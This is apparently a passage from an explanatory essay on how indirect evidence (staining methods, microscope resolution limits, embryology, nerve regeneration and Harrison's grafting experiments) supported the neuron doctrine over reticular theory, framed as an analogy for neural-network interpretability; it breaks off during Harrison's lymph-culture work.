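# How Indirect Evidence Favored Separate Nerve Cells Before Electron Microscopy, and Whether Interpretability Can Work the Same Way

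## Whether nerve cells were separate, and why microscopes could not show it

The neuron doctrine is the view that the nervous system consists of separate cells, each a unit of structure, development, nutrition and function. The rival view, the reticular theory, is that nerve cells or their fibers fuse into one continuous net. Anatomists argued over the two from the 1870s until the 1950s, when electron microscopists first saw the boundary between one nerve cell and the next. Most anatomists had accepted the neuron doctrine long before then, without seeing that boundary. Camillo Golgi, the Italian pathologist who became the doctrine's best-known opponent, admitted in his Nobel lecture, *The neuron doctrine* (Golgi, 1906), that most physiologists, anatomists and pathologists supported it, though he thought it was losing ground.

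Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a related problem. They can read every number inside a network, but they must infer what the network represents or computes with those numbers. Each of the interpretability methods they use for this can mislead. The earlier argument about nerve cells also relied on inference from imperfect methods, and its answer later became known.

In 1885 the reticular theory was dominant. Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann had proposed in 1838 and 1839 that all plant and animal tissues are built from cells. But nobody had clearly applied this cell theory to the fine structure of the nervous system, as Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries on Neuronal Structure*. The influential German anatomist Joseph von Gerlach had described a net of nerve cells in the early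 1870s, and Golgi had described a different one. Contrary findings attracted little notice. For example, Bock (2013) recalls in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine* that the English physiologist Edward Schäfer looked for connections between the nerve elements of jellyfish in 1877 and saw none. Between October 1886 and the end of 1887, Wilhelm His in Leipzig, August Forel in Zurich and Fridtjof Nansen in Bergen openly challenged the reticular theory. They worked on different tissues with different techniques and did not know of one another's studies.

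### The parts of a nerve cell and what a stain does

A nerve cell has a cell body, which holds the nucleus, and extensions that grow out of it, which anatomists call processes. The axon is the single long process that carries impulses away from the cell. The dendrites are branching processes that receive impulses. Neither word existed in 1885. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* (Brown, Bligh and Garden, 2021) reports that Otto Deiters, who had described both kinds of process by 1863, called the axon the "axis cylinder" and the dendrites "protoplasmic processes". Golgi called the axon the "nervous prolongation". Cell bodies, dendrites and the finest branches of axons lie crowded together in the gray matter of the brain and spinal cord, and the argument was about what happens there.

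Anatomists harden nervous tissue, cut it into thin slices, and stain the slices because they are almost transparent. The usual stains of the 1870s were dyes such as carmine and hematoxylin, which stick to some component of the tissue and color it wherever it occurs. In gray matter, these dyes showed many cell bodies and the stumps of their thicker processes, but not the finest branches. Gerlach had done more than most to improve staining with carmine and gold chloride. Bock defends him and his followers against the charge of irrationality, arguing that they reported what they saw with tools too weak to show whether nerve cells were separate.

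Golgi announced his stain, which he called the black reaction, in 1873. He soaked blocks of tissue in potassium dichromate for between a day and more than fifty days, then put them in silver nitrate. These react to form silver chromate, a dark solid that fills certain cells out to their branches. *How Camillo Golgi became "the Golgi"* (Mazzarello, Garbarino and Calligaro, 2009) reports that the stain blackens only about 1 to 5 percent of nerve cells, and that nobody knows why those cells stain and others don't. This sparseness makes the stain useful. The slice would be a solid black mass if every cell turned black, but when only one in fifty does, an observer can follow a single axon a long way through a thick slice.

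### Gerlach's net and Golgi's net

Gerlach and Golgi believed in different nerve nets, and Golgi rejected Gerlach's, though accounts of the dispute often describe them as believing in the same one.

Gerlach believed that the dendrites of different nerve cells fused into a net. In his chapter on the spinal cord in Stricker's *Handbuch der Lehre von den Geweben des Menschen und der Thiere* (1872), a German handbook of human and animal tissues, he described the finest fibers he knew of in the nervous system, joined in a net and connected with the nerve cells of the gray matter. He took these fibers to be the last branches of the dendrites, and he believed that some nerve fibers arose from the net instead of from any one cell. He also reported a coarser mesh of thicker fibers in the cerebrum, which he said was visible at only 60 times magnification.

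Golgi used the black reaction to follow dendrites much further than Gerlach had, and found that they ended freely. Many ran toward the surface of the brain and stopped there in a small swelling or against the wall of a blood vessel. He concluded that dendrites probably fed the cell, though he allowed that they might also take part in its nervous activity. One plausible piece of evidence he gave was that most giant nerve cells of the anglerfish *Lophius* lack dendrites, and that in these cells blood vessels push into the cell body, almost to the nucleus.

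Golgi believed that axons joined the nerve cells together. He sorted the cells into two types. In the first, the axon gives off side branches but remains distinct and usually continues as a nerve fiber. In the second, the axon divides repeatedly until the observer can no longer follow it. Golgi's "diffuse nerve network" included the side branches of the first type, the entire axons of the second, and incoming nerve fibers that divided in the same way as the second. He regarded this network as an organ in its own right, present throughout the gray matter.

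Golgi's account leaves it unclear whether the axon branches in his network fused. Continuity means that the substance of two cells is fused, while contiguity means that the cells touch without fusing. Golgi reported that some connections between fibers formed a closed lattice. He also wrote that the filaments were so fine and entangled that an impulse could pass by contiguity alone, with no need to assume fusion. Yet he concluded that the network proved "anatomical and functional continuity". Mazzarello and colleagues reflect this ambiguity when they describe the network as joined by "direct fusion or intimate contact". *The diffuse nervous network of Camillo Golgi* (Mazzarello, 2011) shows that his drawings also changed. Those he published between 1873 and 1885 depict the axon branches in the cerebellum and the olfactory bulb as independent of one another, and they merge into a net only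 in his 1906 Nobel lecture.

A result can therefore refute one proposed network without refuting the other. Golgi's own finding that dendrites end freely refutes Gerlach's network. A gap between axon branches would refute fusion, but Golgi could still have answered that the contacts were so numerous that they tied the cells together as firmly as fusion would.

### Four claims in one doctrine

The neuron doctrine is similarly loose because it bundles several claims. In *Observations of synaptic structures*, Guillery (2004) lists nerve cells as the developmental, functional, structural and trophic units of the nervous system ("trophic" refers to the nutrition that keeps a cell and its fibers alive). Guillery (2007) argues in *Relating the neuron doctrine to the cell theory* that the doctrine goes well beyond applying the cell theory to nerves. One could accept that nervous tissue develops from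 cells, as all tissue does, and still doubt that each nerve cell works as a unit. The two sides expected different findings for each claim.

| Claim | What supporters of the neuron doctrine expected | What supporters of a net expected |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Every process ends freely; cells touch without fusing | Processes of different cells run into one another: dendrites for Gerlach, axon branches in the stronger reading of Golgi |
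| Development | One embryonic cell, the neuroblast, puts out the axon and dendrites of one nerve cell | Fibers form from chains of cells, or cells connect from the start, or separate cells fuse later |
| Nutrition | A fiber cut off from its cell body dies, and the damage stops at the limits of that cell | Fibers sustain one another through the net, so damage spreads over a wider territory |
| Function | Each cell receives and sends impulses as a unit and acts on others at points of contact | The net carries impulses in any direction, and cells act in groups |

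The entries in the right-hand column are less firm than those in the middle. For example, Golgi doubted that anyone had shown embryonic nerve cells to be independent, and added that even if they were, nothing guaranteed that they stayed so. A theory that allows fusion at any stage rules out very little, but his logic is sound, since cells that begin apart may later join.

The other claims can also be true or false independently of one another. Two cells joined by a thin thread might each depend on their own nucleus for upkeep, so damage to one would stop at the junction even though the junction was continuous. Separate cells might also always act in groups. Golgi relied on this last possibility when he argued that it makes little sense to speak of the individual action of any one cell, since a single nerve fiber has connections with countless cells in distant parts of the brain. His argument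 against functional independence does not require the cells to be fused.

So only observations of structure bear directly on whether nerve cells fuse. The obvious approach was to look where two cells meet.

### What a light microscope could resolve

A lens cannot bring light to a perfect point. Every point in the specimen becomes a small blurred disk in the image, and when two points lie too close together their disks merge. The physicist Ernst Abbe's formula gives the smallest separation at which a microscope can still tell two things apart:

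d = wavelength / (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in. Green light has a wavelength of 550 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter), and the best oil-immersion lenses have an aperture of about 1.4, so d = 550 / 2.8, or about 196 nanometers. The gap that electron microscopists eventually found between nerve cells is about 20 nanometers wide, a tenth of that. More magnification doesn't help, because it enlarges the blur too. Resolving 20 nanometers with the same lens would require a wavelength of 56 nanometers, far into the ultraviolet, where glass is opaque.

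Those figures are too optimistic for the preparations that mattered most. Golgi mounted his slices under a layer of resin without a cover glass, and many are very thick, some more than 150 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter). To photograph the surviving slices without damaging them, Bentivoglio and colleagues used a dry lens with an aperture of 0.65. For that lens, the same formula gives a limit of about 423 nanometers, some twenty times the width of the gap. In thick slices, axon branches that cross at different depths can also look as if they meet, even when they are well apart. Mazzarello and colleagues attribute Golgi's net to this overlapping and interlocking of branches from different cells.

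Two cells 20 nanometers apart looked fused under a light microscope, so an observer who saw one process run into another had not shown that the cells were continuous. Failing to see a bridge did not show that there was none, either. A single thread thinner than 196 nanometers may show up as a faint line if it stains well and lies by itself, but nobody will see it if it takes no stain or lies close beside other threads. Golgi used skin to argue that such bridges could have been missed. Anatomists had thought the cells of its deeper layer were independent until better methods revealed bundles of fine fibrils passing from one to the next. He suggested that nerve cells might turn out the same way.

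In 1887 the zoologist Nansen argued that nerve cells do not, as a rule, fuse directly with one another. He had learned the black reaction at Golgi's university in Pavia, and he had a good microscope and many preparations of marine animals. He reasoned that if nerve cells usually combined by direct fusion, fusions should be common, yet he had not found one "of indubitable nature". This is reasonable evidence against bridges thick enough to see, such as those in Gerlach's coarse mesh. It is much weaker evidence against bridges too thin for his microscope to resolve, because he would have seen the same thing whether or not they were there. The word "indubitable" also matters, because an observer working near the microscope's limit will meet doubtful cases and has to decide which way to count them.

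The black reaction added its own uncertainty. A black process might stop because the cell ended there or because the silver had not stained the rest of it. The stain also colored few cells, which made single cells clear but meant that it rarely showed both sides of a junction. If it picked cells independently, at a rate of 1 to 5 percent, it would blacken both members of a given pair of neighbors between once in 10,000 cases and once in 400. The images therefore left plenty of room for interpretation. Mazzarello (2018), in *From images to physiology*, calls the later quarrel between Golgi and the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal a case of theory-driven perception, since the two men drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of preparation.

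Researchers had to rely on indirect evidence, meaning observations of something other than the boundary itself that should differ depending on whether the boundary exists. They could watch where a fiber comes from in the embryo, for example, or cut it and see how far the damage travels. Connecting each observation to the boundary requires an assumption that may be false. Triangulation is an attempt to get around this problem by supporting one claim with several methods that would go wrong for different reasons. A silver stain that stops short of the true end of a process can make a continuous net look like separate cells, but it cannot make a cut fiber die back to a particular point. A cutting experiment therefore adds much more support than a second silver stain with the same fault.

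## Cajal's stained embryos and young animals

Cajal made the black reaction more reliable mainly by changing the tissue he used it on. The psychiatrist Luis Simarro first showed him slides prepared with it in Madrid in 1887, and Cajal found its results on brain tissue unpredictable. Much of the trouble came from myelin, a fatty sheath that forms around many axons as an animal matures. De Carlos and Borrell (2007) report in *A historical reflection of the contributions of Cajal and Golgi* that most sheathed axons took up no silver, so Cajal turned to young animals and embryos, in which the sheaths had not yet formed. This removed one cause of false endings, because an axon in adult tissue can seem to stop where its sheath begins.

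Fibers in a young brain are also shorter and fewer, according to Scientific American's *The Father of Modern Neuroscience Discovered the Basic Unit*. An observer therefore has a better chance of following one from its cell body to its end before it leaves the slice or disappears among its neighbors. Cajal also changed the staining method by using stronger solutions, soaking the tissue for longer, and repeating the treatment on each block. According to *Cajal's debt to Golgi* (Jones, 2010), few scientists could get the stain to work until Cajal combined these changes with the use of infant animals.

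Young tissue has an obvious drawback, since a fiber that ends freely in an embryo may simply not have finished growing.

### Baskets and climbing fibers

Cajal published his first paper based on the stain in May 1888, on the bird cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The outer part of the cerebellum has three layers. The outermost, the molecular layer, contains small star-shaped cells. The next is a row of large Purkinje cells, whose dendrites spread upward into the molecular layer. The third, the granular layer, is packed with tiny granule cells. Because each kind of cell keeps to its own layer, an observer can often tell what lies beside a black fiber even when the neighboring cell is unstained.

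Cajal followed the axons of the star-shaped cells and saw that they gave off branches that turned down toward the Purkinje cells, divided again, and wrapped around the Purkinje cell bodies like baskets. Sotelo (2008), in *Viewing the Cerebellum through the Eyes of Ramón Y Cajal*, recounts that Cajal found these branches ending freely, without joining other axons. In the paper reporting this, Cajal wrote that he had also searched the brains of humans, monkeys and dogs and had seen no axon branch fuse with another. DeFelipe (2015), in *The dendritic spine story*, translates his conclusion that each nerve cell is "an absolutely autonomous physiological canton". Cajal's second paper that year, on the bird retina, also reported free endings.

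If the axons of the cerebellum's star-shaped cells end in baskets around the Purkinje cells, Jones explains, then the star-shaped cells can influence the rest of the brain only through the Purkinje cells. An impulse then has to pass from the basket into the cell inside it. Golgi believed instead that the axons ran into a network in the granular layer, and that other fibers left this network for the white matter, the mass of long fibers underneath.

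Cajal found a similar arrangement in the climbing fibers, which he described in detail in August 1888. A climbing fiber comes up from the white matter, reaches a Purkinje cell, and winds along the main branches of that cell's dendrites. It follows this single cell over a long distance, which is hard to reconcile with Golgi's claim that incoming fibers divided repeatedly until they lost their individuality in the network.

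In his Nobel lecture, *The structure and connexions of neurons*, Ramón y Cajal (1906) argued that such structures make no sense if nerve cells are continuous. If an axon's substance ran into the Purkinje cell, one junction would be enough to carry the impulse across, and a cage of fine branches or a fiber that runs closely along the dendrites as they divide would add little. If the cells only touch, a larger area of contact could plausibly help the impulse pass. The argument has some force, but it assumes that nervous tissue contains nothing superfluous. A supporter of the net could reply that many junctions are better than one even when the cells are fused, and nobody in 1888 knew enough about how impulses cross between cells to rule that out.

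The regularity of the endings is better evidence. The black reaction can fail partway along a fiber, but if it failed at random, the fibers would seem to stop in all sorts of places. Suppose the basket of branches around a Purkinje cell body takes up a tenth of an axon's length and the stain stops at random points. Four axons in a row would then all stop inside a basket only once in 10,000 tries. Cajal kept finding that the branches ended around Purkinje cell bodies, so random failure is a poor explanation.

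A staining fault that always occurred at the same place would explain the pattern as well as real endings do. For instance, the silver might never enter a very thin thread leading from the basket into the Purkinje cell. Cajal's own work shows that axons could mislead him in this way. In May 1888 he wrote that he had never seen the axons of granule cells, the most common cells in his slides, enter the molecular layer. Three months later he reported that they do enter it and form long parallel fibers there, so he had previously missed the whole upper part of these axons.

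### The check with methylene blue

Using a stain with different chemistry could test for a fault in the silver. In 1886 the German physician Paul Ehrlich injected methylene blue into the blood vessels of living animals and found that it colored their nerve fibers. The histologist Alexander Dogiel later adapted the method to thin slices of freshly cut brain. Neither version uses silver chromate, so a quirk in how silver chromate forms should not affect where the blue color stops.

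In his Nobel lecture, Ramón y Cajal said that he and Dogiel had both used methylene blue to confirm the contact between the baskets and the Purkinje cells. This counts strongly against the idea that the baskets were an artifact of the silver stain.

Methylene blue could also have proved Cajal wrong, and in one case it seemed to. In 1888 he had reported that short thorns, now called dendritic spines, cover the dendrites of Purkinje cells. Golgi and the Swiss-born anatomist Albert Kölliker thought they were silver chromate needles that had crystallized on the cell's surface. In 1895 a researcher named Meyer reported that he could not find the spines with a version of the methylene blue method. According to DeFelipe, Cajal repeated Meyer's procedure and found that it colored the dendrites too faintly for spines to show. When he modified the procedure, the spines appeared.

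A researcher who keeps adjusting a method until it gives the expected picture may be fooling himself. But Cajal could point to a specific defect in Meyer's slides, and other researchers later saw the spines with methylene blue. Even Golgi drew them in 1901, though he did not discuss them in his text. DeFelipe thinks the new evidence from methylene blue probably changed Golgi's mind.

The check was less useful for deciding whether cells fuse. Methylene blue was an excellent test of whether the spines were silver chromate crystals, because those crystals cannot appear in tissue that contains no silver. But neither stain could reveal a thread too thin to see with a light microscope, and either might leave the finest branches uncolored. If both colors stop at the basket, the visible part of the fiber probably stops there, though an invisible part may continue.

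Cajal's list of methods also makes the evidence look somewhat broader than it was. He told his audience in 1906 that "the concordant revelations of several methods" had established how axons end. He named the methods of Golgi, Cox and Ehrlich, and a newer group of stains for neurofibrils, the fine threads inside nerve cells. The Cox method is a variant of Golgi's that uses mercury instead of silver, so agreement between the two adds little evidence. Cajal allowed that a future stain might still reveal filaments tying nerve cells together, as creepers tie together trees in a tropical forest.

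### Earlier reports and the Berlin demonstration

Before Cajal, others had failed to find fused nerve cells in very different animals. In 1877 the naturalist George Romanes asked Schäfer to find out whether jellyfish have nerves. Schäfer stained the tissue with gold chloride, as Gerlach had done with the brain, and traced individual fibers. He wrote that each one was "entirely distinct" and nowhere continuous with any other. His result did not depend on silver chromate or on tissue from young vertebrates. But it had little bearing on the gray matter of the vertebrate brain, where the fibers are far more crowded. Schäfer did not present it as an objection to anyone's theory, and Bock notes that his published text does not mention the nerve net.

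Nansen presented his result from marine animals as an objection. The Bergen Museum printed his monograph in 1887, and Bock quotes from it, so Jones is mistaken in stating that Nansen never published his work with the black reaction. The monograph had little influence, perhaps because, as Bock suggests, many people at the time doubted whether findings in animals applied to humans. It was also hard to convince others with Nansen's evidence, because a skeptic could always say that he had missed a fusion.

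Cajal could put a slide under the microscope and let a colleague follow an axon to a basket. But at first hardly anyone outside Spain read his papers, and anyone who doubted the junctions needed to see the slides, because the drawings were composites. He explained in a 1927 letter that he copied each cell precisely and then combined cells from several slices in one picture. Because the stain blackens so few cells, such a drawing can show two neighbors side by side that never appeared together in any one slice.

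In October 1889 Cajal traveled to Berlin at his own expense for the meeting of the German Anatomical Society, taking his Zeiss microscope and a box of his best slides. Kölliker, the most respected histologist in Germany, was among those who looked at them. He had accepted Gerlach's theory, and although he had visited Pavia in 1888, he had been unable to get Golgi's stain to work. Cajal's slides won him over. De Carlos and Borrell report that Kölliker told Cajal, "I have discovered you", and promised to make the discovery known in Germany. Kölliker learned Spanish and later confirmed many of Cajal's findings himself.

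Kölliker's change of mind carries some weight because he had held the opposite view and did not simply defer to Cajal afterward. As late as 1896 he still rejected dendritic spines. His support shows that a skilled, initially unsympathetic observer could see axons ending where Cajal said they did, but the stain may not have reached the true ends of those axons, and Kölliker could not have ruled this out by looking at the same stained slides.

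### Golgi's reading of the same fibers

Golgi also examined the axons of the star-shaped cells, and he denied that they ended at the Purkinje cells. In his Nobel lecture, he said he had verified that these fibers only pass close to the Purkinje cells on their way to the network in the granular layer. He supported this with two drawings, in which bundles of fine fibers run down across the surface of the Purkinje cells and divide repeatedly below. He presented one of the drawings as an exact copy of what he had seen.

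If Golgi was right, Cajal's baskets were incompletely stained fibers. This is a serious objection because a stain can easily miss the rest of a fiber but seldom shows a fiber where there is none, so seeing a fiber continue is normally stronger evidence than seeing it stop.

But Golgi had to be sure that the fiber below the Purkinje cell was the same one he had followed from above. The basket narrows to a point beneath the cell body, at the top of the granular layer, which contains the branches of many other axons. In a thick slice, a black branch from another cell could lie just under the tip of the basket and look like its continuation. This mistake was less likely in Cajal's young tissue, which contained fewer fibers. Golgi's theory also led him to expect the fibers to continue, because it held that the star-shaped cells could reach the white matter only through the network, while Cajal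 had come to expect free endings.

More slides of the same kind could hardly have resolved the disagreement, because each man could explain the other's images by a known weakness of the stain. Methylene blue helped Cajal's case somewhat, because it also showed fibers ending in baskets, which could not be explained by silver staining that stopped too early. Electron microscopists eventually settled the matter in his favor. Sotelo (2010), in *Camillo Golgi and Santigo Ramon y Cajal*, reports that they confirmed almost all of the cerebellar circuit Cajal had described, including the endings around the Purkinje cell body and the first stretch of its axon.

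### Whether endings in young tissue stay free in adults

Free endings in young animals do not show that nerve cells stay separate. Golgi pointed out that separate cells may join later, and the German anatomist Hans Held subsequently claimed that they fuse in adulthood. Some of these endings may even be growth cones, the moving tips of axons that have not yet reached their targets.

Cajal had good reason to know that a nerve ending in a newborn animal may look quite different a few months later. In 1889 he studied newborn and month-old dogs and 15-day-old cats, and described fibers that came up from the white matter and branched around the bodies of Purkinje cells like birds' nests. He thought he had found a new type of fiber. Sotelo (2008) explains that they were young climbing fibers, which at first surround the cell body and only later move up onto the dendrites. Cajal corrected the error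 in February 1890, after he had found the stages in between. The fibers had changed position and showed no sign of fusion, but he could learn this only by following them into older animals.

The baskets also appeared in adult tissue, which helped Cajal's case. De Carlos and Borrell say that the 1888 paper dealt with the developing cerebellum of birds, but Garrison, Morton and Norman, in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography*, list it as the first demonstration of contact between nerve cells in the adult. The surviving material points to adult birds. Cajal's caption identifies the animal in his drawing as a hen, and DeFelipe reproduces one of Cajal's slides from an adult bird, with a basket clearly visible.

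Later evidence came from other adult tissue. Cajal had first seen small swellings at the ends of axons around the motor cells of the spinal cord in embryos and in animals a few days old. In his Nobel lecture he reported that Held and another anatomist, Auerbach, had since found the same swellings well developed in adult mammals. Held and Cajal agreed that the endings persist into adulthood, but Held believed they were fused with the cell beneath, while Cajal believed a boundary remained. Using a newer silver stain, Cajal had also found that some side branches of Purkinje cell axons in dogs and humans end in tiny rings on the dendrites of other Purkinje cells.

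Animals a few days old already breathe, suck and react to touch. If their nerve cells meet only by contact, then impulses can pass between cells without fusion, and nobody needs to assume a continuous net to explain how a nervous system works. The cells could still fuse later, as Golgi suggested.

Cajal's best adult examples also came from places where a thick or distinctive ending lies against a large cell in a known position. Connections are harder to see in most of the gray matter. In the cerebral cortex, thin axon branches cross the dendrites of many cells, with no basket to mark where they meet. In 1933, after more than forty years of studying the cortex, Cajal still complained of the "insurmountable difficulties" of analyzing its connections. For those connections, he was extrapolating from what he had seen more clearly elsewhere.

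## How nerve fibers grow: embryos, growth cones and tissue culture

The neuron doctrine holds that each nerve cell develops from one embryonic cell. If so, an axon growing toward a distant target has a free end until it arrives, and it cannot be part of a net before then. Anatomists could look for that free end in embryos without having to see the boundary between two cells.

### Three accounts of a fiber's origin

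In *Embryonic Transplantation and Development of the Nervous System*, the American embryologist Ross Harrison (1908) described the rival accounts of how nerve fibers grow and said that none yet had enough support from authorities to prevail.

Wilhelm His argued for outgrowth, in which one neuroblast puts out the whole axon, which lengthens until it reaches its target. The German physiologist Victor Hensen had proposed in 1864 that dividing cells in the embryo never separate completely but stay joined by bridges of protoplasm, the living substance of the cell. He thought the bridges that carry impulses turn into nerve fibers and the rest disappear. In the catenary theory, a fiber forms from a row of cells along its route. Each cell makes a stretch of the fiber, the stretches fuse, and the remains of the cells become the Schwann cells that form the fiber's sheath. Theodor Schwann had held a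 version of this theory, and John Beard, Anton Dohrn and Albrecht Bethe later defended it. *The discovery of the growth cone* (Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría, 2015) calls Hensen's theory "catenary", but Cajal used the name for the theory that a chain of cells forms the fiber.

Hensen's theory was the most direct threat to the neuron doctrine, because it held that nerve cells were continuous from the start. It also explained how a fiber connects to the right muscle or patch of skin, since the two are attached all along. Harrison thought this explanation was the theory's main support, and that few observations favored it. The catenary theory also threatened the doctrine, because if many cells make one axon, a nerve cell and its axon are not a single cell.

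Wilhelm His was the first to state the outgrowth account clearly, in 1886. By then he had used ordinary stains to study a dozen human embryos between two and eight and a half weeks old, and had found that nerves reached further into the limbs with age, as far as the fingers. He also saw that young axons were continuous with embryonic nerve cells, or neuroblasts. He inferred that the axon is an extension of the neuroblast and that nerve cells begin as independent units. At about the same time, August Forel used evidence from injured nerves to argue that nerve cells are independent.

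His had to treat different embryos as successive stages of one process, which is reasonable. He also had to assume that a fiber ended where he lost sight of it, but Hensen's supporters had no reason to accept that. Harrison (1906) explains in *Further experiments on the development of peripheral nerves* that, on their view, a nerve path exists for some time before anyone can see it. A bridge that thickened gradually from the spinal cord outward would look just like a growing fiber in a series of dead embryos.

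Ordinary stains could not settle the catenary theory either. In a young motor nerve, delicate fibers run back to cells in the spinal cord but also cling to spindle-shaped cells, the future Schwann cells. A stained section does not show which kind of cell made the fibers. Harrison printed Bethe's picture of such a nerve near one by His and concluded that choosing between them had been largely a matter of interpretation.

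### Growth cones in fixed embryos

In 1890 Cajal used the black reaction to look at the growing ends of nerve fibers. De Castro, López-Mascaraque and De Carlos (2007), in *Cajal*, report that he worked on the spinal cords of chick embryos after three and four days of incubation, because he could not get good stains from younger ones. He followed axons that cross the cord from one side to the other and found that they ended in conical swellings, which he named growth cones. Some had short spines, and others had flat triangular extensions that seemed to push between the neighboring cells. At a congress in Berlin that year, Michael von Lenhossék also described the free ends of growing fibers, though Tamariz and Varela-Echavarría point out that he did not mention a special structure at the ends.

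A preserved section cannot show movement, so Cajal had to infer it. No two growth cones looked alike, and he interpreted them as still images of a structure that keeps changing shape. In 1892 he suggested that neuroblasts might move like amoebas toward chemicals released by other cells. He compared the growth cone to "a living battering-ram" in 1917, ten years after Harrison had watched one move, so the 1892 proposal is better evidence of his foresight.

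The variety of shapes was only weak evidence of movement. Preserving fluid distorts soft tissue, and a stain may fill one tip more completely than another, so motionless tips might also have appeared in many shapes. The spines were ambiguous too. Held drew a growing fiber that frayed into fine filaments at its end, and he took these to be protoplasmic bridges that other cells had already formed. In 1906 he proposed a compromise with Hensen's theory, in which the fiber grows out from the nerve cell but only inside such bridges. Cajal examined similar material with the same methods and saw a free tip between the cells.

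Cajal had better evidence against the catenary theory from the order in which nerve fibers and their covering cells appear. In his Nobel lecture, he reported results from a newer silver stain that colors the neurofibrils in a growing axon. On the second day of incubation, the chick's motor and sensory nerves already consisted of thin, unbroken processes leading out of nerve cells. The cells that cover the nerves appeared on the fourth day, so a chain of them could not have built the fibers.

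The silver may have colored the fibers and missed the cells of the chain, since it stains little else in a young nerve cell. But Cajal could also cite Kölliker, His and others, who had found no nuclei inside certain motor nerves close to the brain, even in advanced embryos. *The Growth and Histogenesis of the Cerebrospinal Nerves in Mammals*, a study made at Johns Hopkins University chiefly on pig embryos, likewise describes most peripheral nerves as beginning with naked processes that grow out of cells.

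### Regrowth of a cut nerve

Supporters of the catenary theory also drew on experiments with older animals. Several researchers had cut a nerve and placed an obstacle between the two ends to stop them from rejoining. Three or four months later, the part beyond the cut often contained new fibers, although no visible cord connected it to the rest of the nerve. Bethe and others concluded that the severed part could regrow by itself, which would mean that a nerve fiber could form without a nerve cell.

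Aldo Perroncito, who worked in Golgi's laboratory, and Cajal both studied the first few days after a nerve is cut. Cajal cut the sciatic nerve, the large nerve of the hind leg, in rabbits, dogs and cats that were a few weeks old. In animals killed after three days, he found many fibers sprouting from the central stump, the part still connected to the spinal cord. He could follow a single fiber from its old portion, which had a myelin sheath, into a thinner, paler portion without one. The new portion ran into the scar, often branched there, and ended in a button-like swelling. In Cajal's animals, sprouts seemed to enter the scar at the end of the second day or the start of the third. Perroncito found that the process began earlier, at the start of the second day.

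Cajal argued that this timing ruled out a chain of cells, because the sprouts appeared before the Schwann cells had multiplied and formed the bands that supposedly produced new fibers. By 72 hours, some sprouts had crossed the scar into the severed part, and the buttons at their tips pointed away from the spinal cord. The catenary theory does not explain why the tips would face one way. Cajal also found that the finest fibers in the bands always continued into fibers from the scar and never occurred as separate pieces.

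These observations showed that a nerve can regrow from the center, but not that it always does, so the experiments with obstacles still needed an explanation. Cajal accepted that the far part recovered in them, but denied that the obstacle had isolated it. He and the Romanian neurologist Gheorghe Marinesco examined the tissue in between with the new silver stain, which colors fibers without myelin that earlier researchers' stains had missed. They found a great many of these fibers, scattered among the muscles in a loose mesh and reaching the far part by long detours.

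The catenary result had thus depended on not seeing fibers. Nobody could prove that every new fiber in these experiments had arrived by a detour, but anyone who still claimed that the severed part regrew by itself now had to show that nothing had grown in from outside. Harrison judged in 1908 that no one had shown this.

Golgi opposed the neuron doctrine, but he accepted Perroncito's finding that new fibers always come from existing fibers still connected to their cell of origin. Another of his pupils, Purpura, had reached the same conclusion with the black reaction, and a Russian researcher, Krassin, had done so with methylene blue, so the finding is unlikely to be an error peculiar to Cajal's new stain. Regeneration is only indirect evidence about embryos, however, because an injured adult nerve might rebuild its fibers differently from how they first formed.

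### Frog embryos with parts removed

*Concepts of Nerve Fiber Development, 1839-1930 (1971)*, a history of the dispute, concludes that all three theories came from observation, but that observation could not settle which was right. Harrison had come to the same view by 1904 and began removing parts of frog embryos to see which ones a nerve fiber needs.

Harrison operated on embryos about 3 millimeters long, before any nerve was visible. In the first experiment he cut a thin strip from the back, which removed the source of the Schwann cells and sensory nerve cells but left the motor cells in the lower half of the spinal cord. The motor nerves still grew, as bare fibers, and he traced some of them to the lowest part of the belly muscles, as far as these nerves extend in the adult.

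He then did the reverse, removing the lower half of the cord and leaving the source of the Schwann cells. Counting each side of an embryo as a separate case, he found sensory nerves but no motor nerves in the belly wall in seven of ten cases. Two others, in which he had removed the motor cells less completely, also had some motor nerves, and the last had neither kind. Harrison admitted that a negative result needed more cases, and that a scar in the path of the nerves had probably hindered their growth. But the sensory nerves usually got past the scar, and motor fibers appeared only where motor cells remained. The Schwann cells were neither necessary for a motor fiber nor able to make one alone.

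Hensen's theory was harder to test in this way. It held that nerve cells help turn bridges into fibers, so both theories predicted that removing the nerve cells would leave no nerves. Harrison changed the fibers' surroundings instead. He cut out the spinal cord of the trunk and let loose embryonic tissue fill the space. Fibers from the brain that normally run down inside the cord grew into this tissue, even though any bridges inside the cord had been removed with it. He followed some of these fibers for nine or ten body segments. He also grafted pieces of cord under the belly skin of embryos that had no cord of their own, and found nerves running from the grafts in directions that no normal nerve takes.

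The German anatomist Hermann Braus had contrary evidence. He grafted limb buds from tadpoles that had never had nerves onto normal tadpoles. No nerves developed in these limbs, so he concluded that a limb normally supplies some of the material for its nerve fibers. When Harrison repeated the experiment with wood frogs and toads, the nerveless limbs usually did acquire nerves, in the normal arrangement. Since he had used other species, Harrison claimed only that Braus's result did not hold generally. His result still weakens Braus's argument, because if a limb's own bridges were essential to its nerves, the limbs in Harrison's experiment should also have remained without nerves.

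Harrison conceded that Hensen was partly right. Some nerves connect with their targets very early, when the two lie less than a cell's width apart, and then lengthen as the target moves away. The nerve that serves the row of sense organs along a tadpole's side forms this way, and ends up stretching from the head to the tip of the tail. A long nerve therefore doesn't prove that its tip grew a long way. Even in these cases, the cell first has to grow a short process across the gap.

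### Nerve tissue in a drop of lymph

In all these experiments the fibers had grown through living tissue, which might have contributed to them, so Held could still say they had grown inside bridges belonging to other cells. Harrison doubted that all of Held's bridges existed in the living embryo, since preserving fluid can make protein clot into threads. Even if they did, he argued, they were too fine for anyone to tell whether a nerve fiber grew inside them or wound among them like a vine on a lattice.

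He therefore tried to grow nerve fibers outside the body. His first attempts, in salt solutions and in the body cavities of embryos, failed. He suspected that a fiber cannot grow out of a solid mass of cells into a liquid, so he used clotted frog lymph as a support. The clot's fine threads could hold up a fiber, as Held's bridges might, but could not turn into one.

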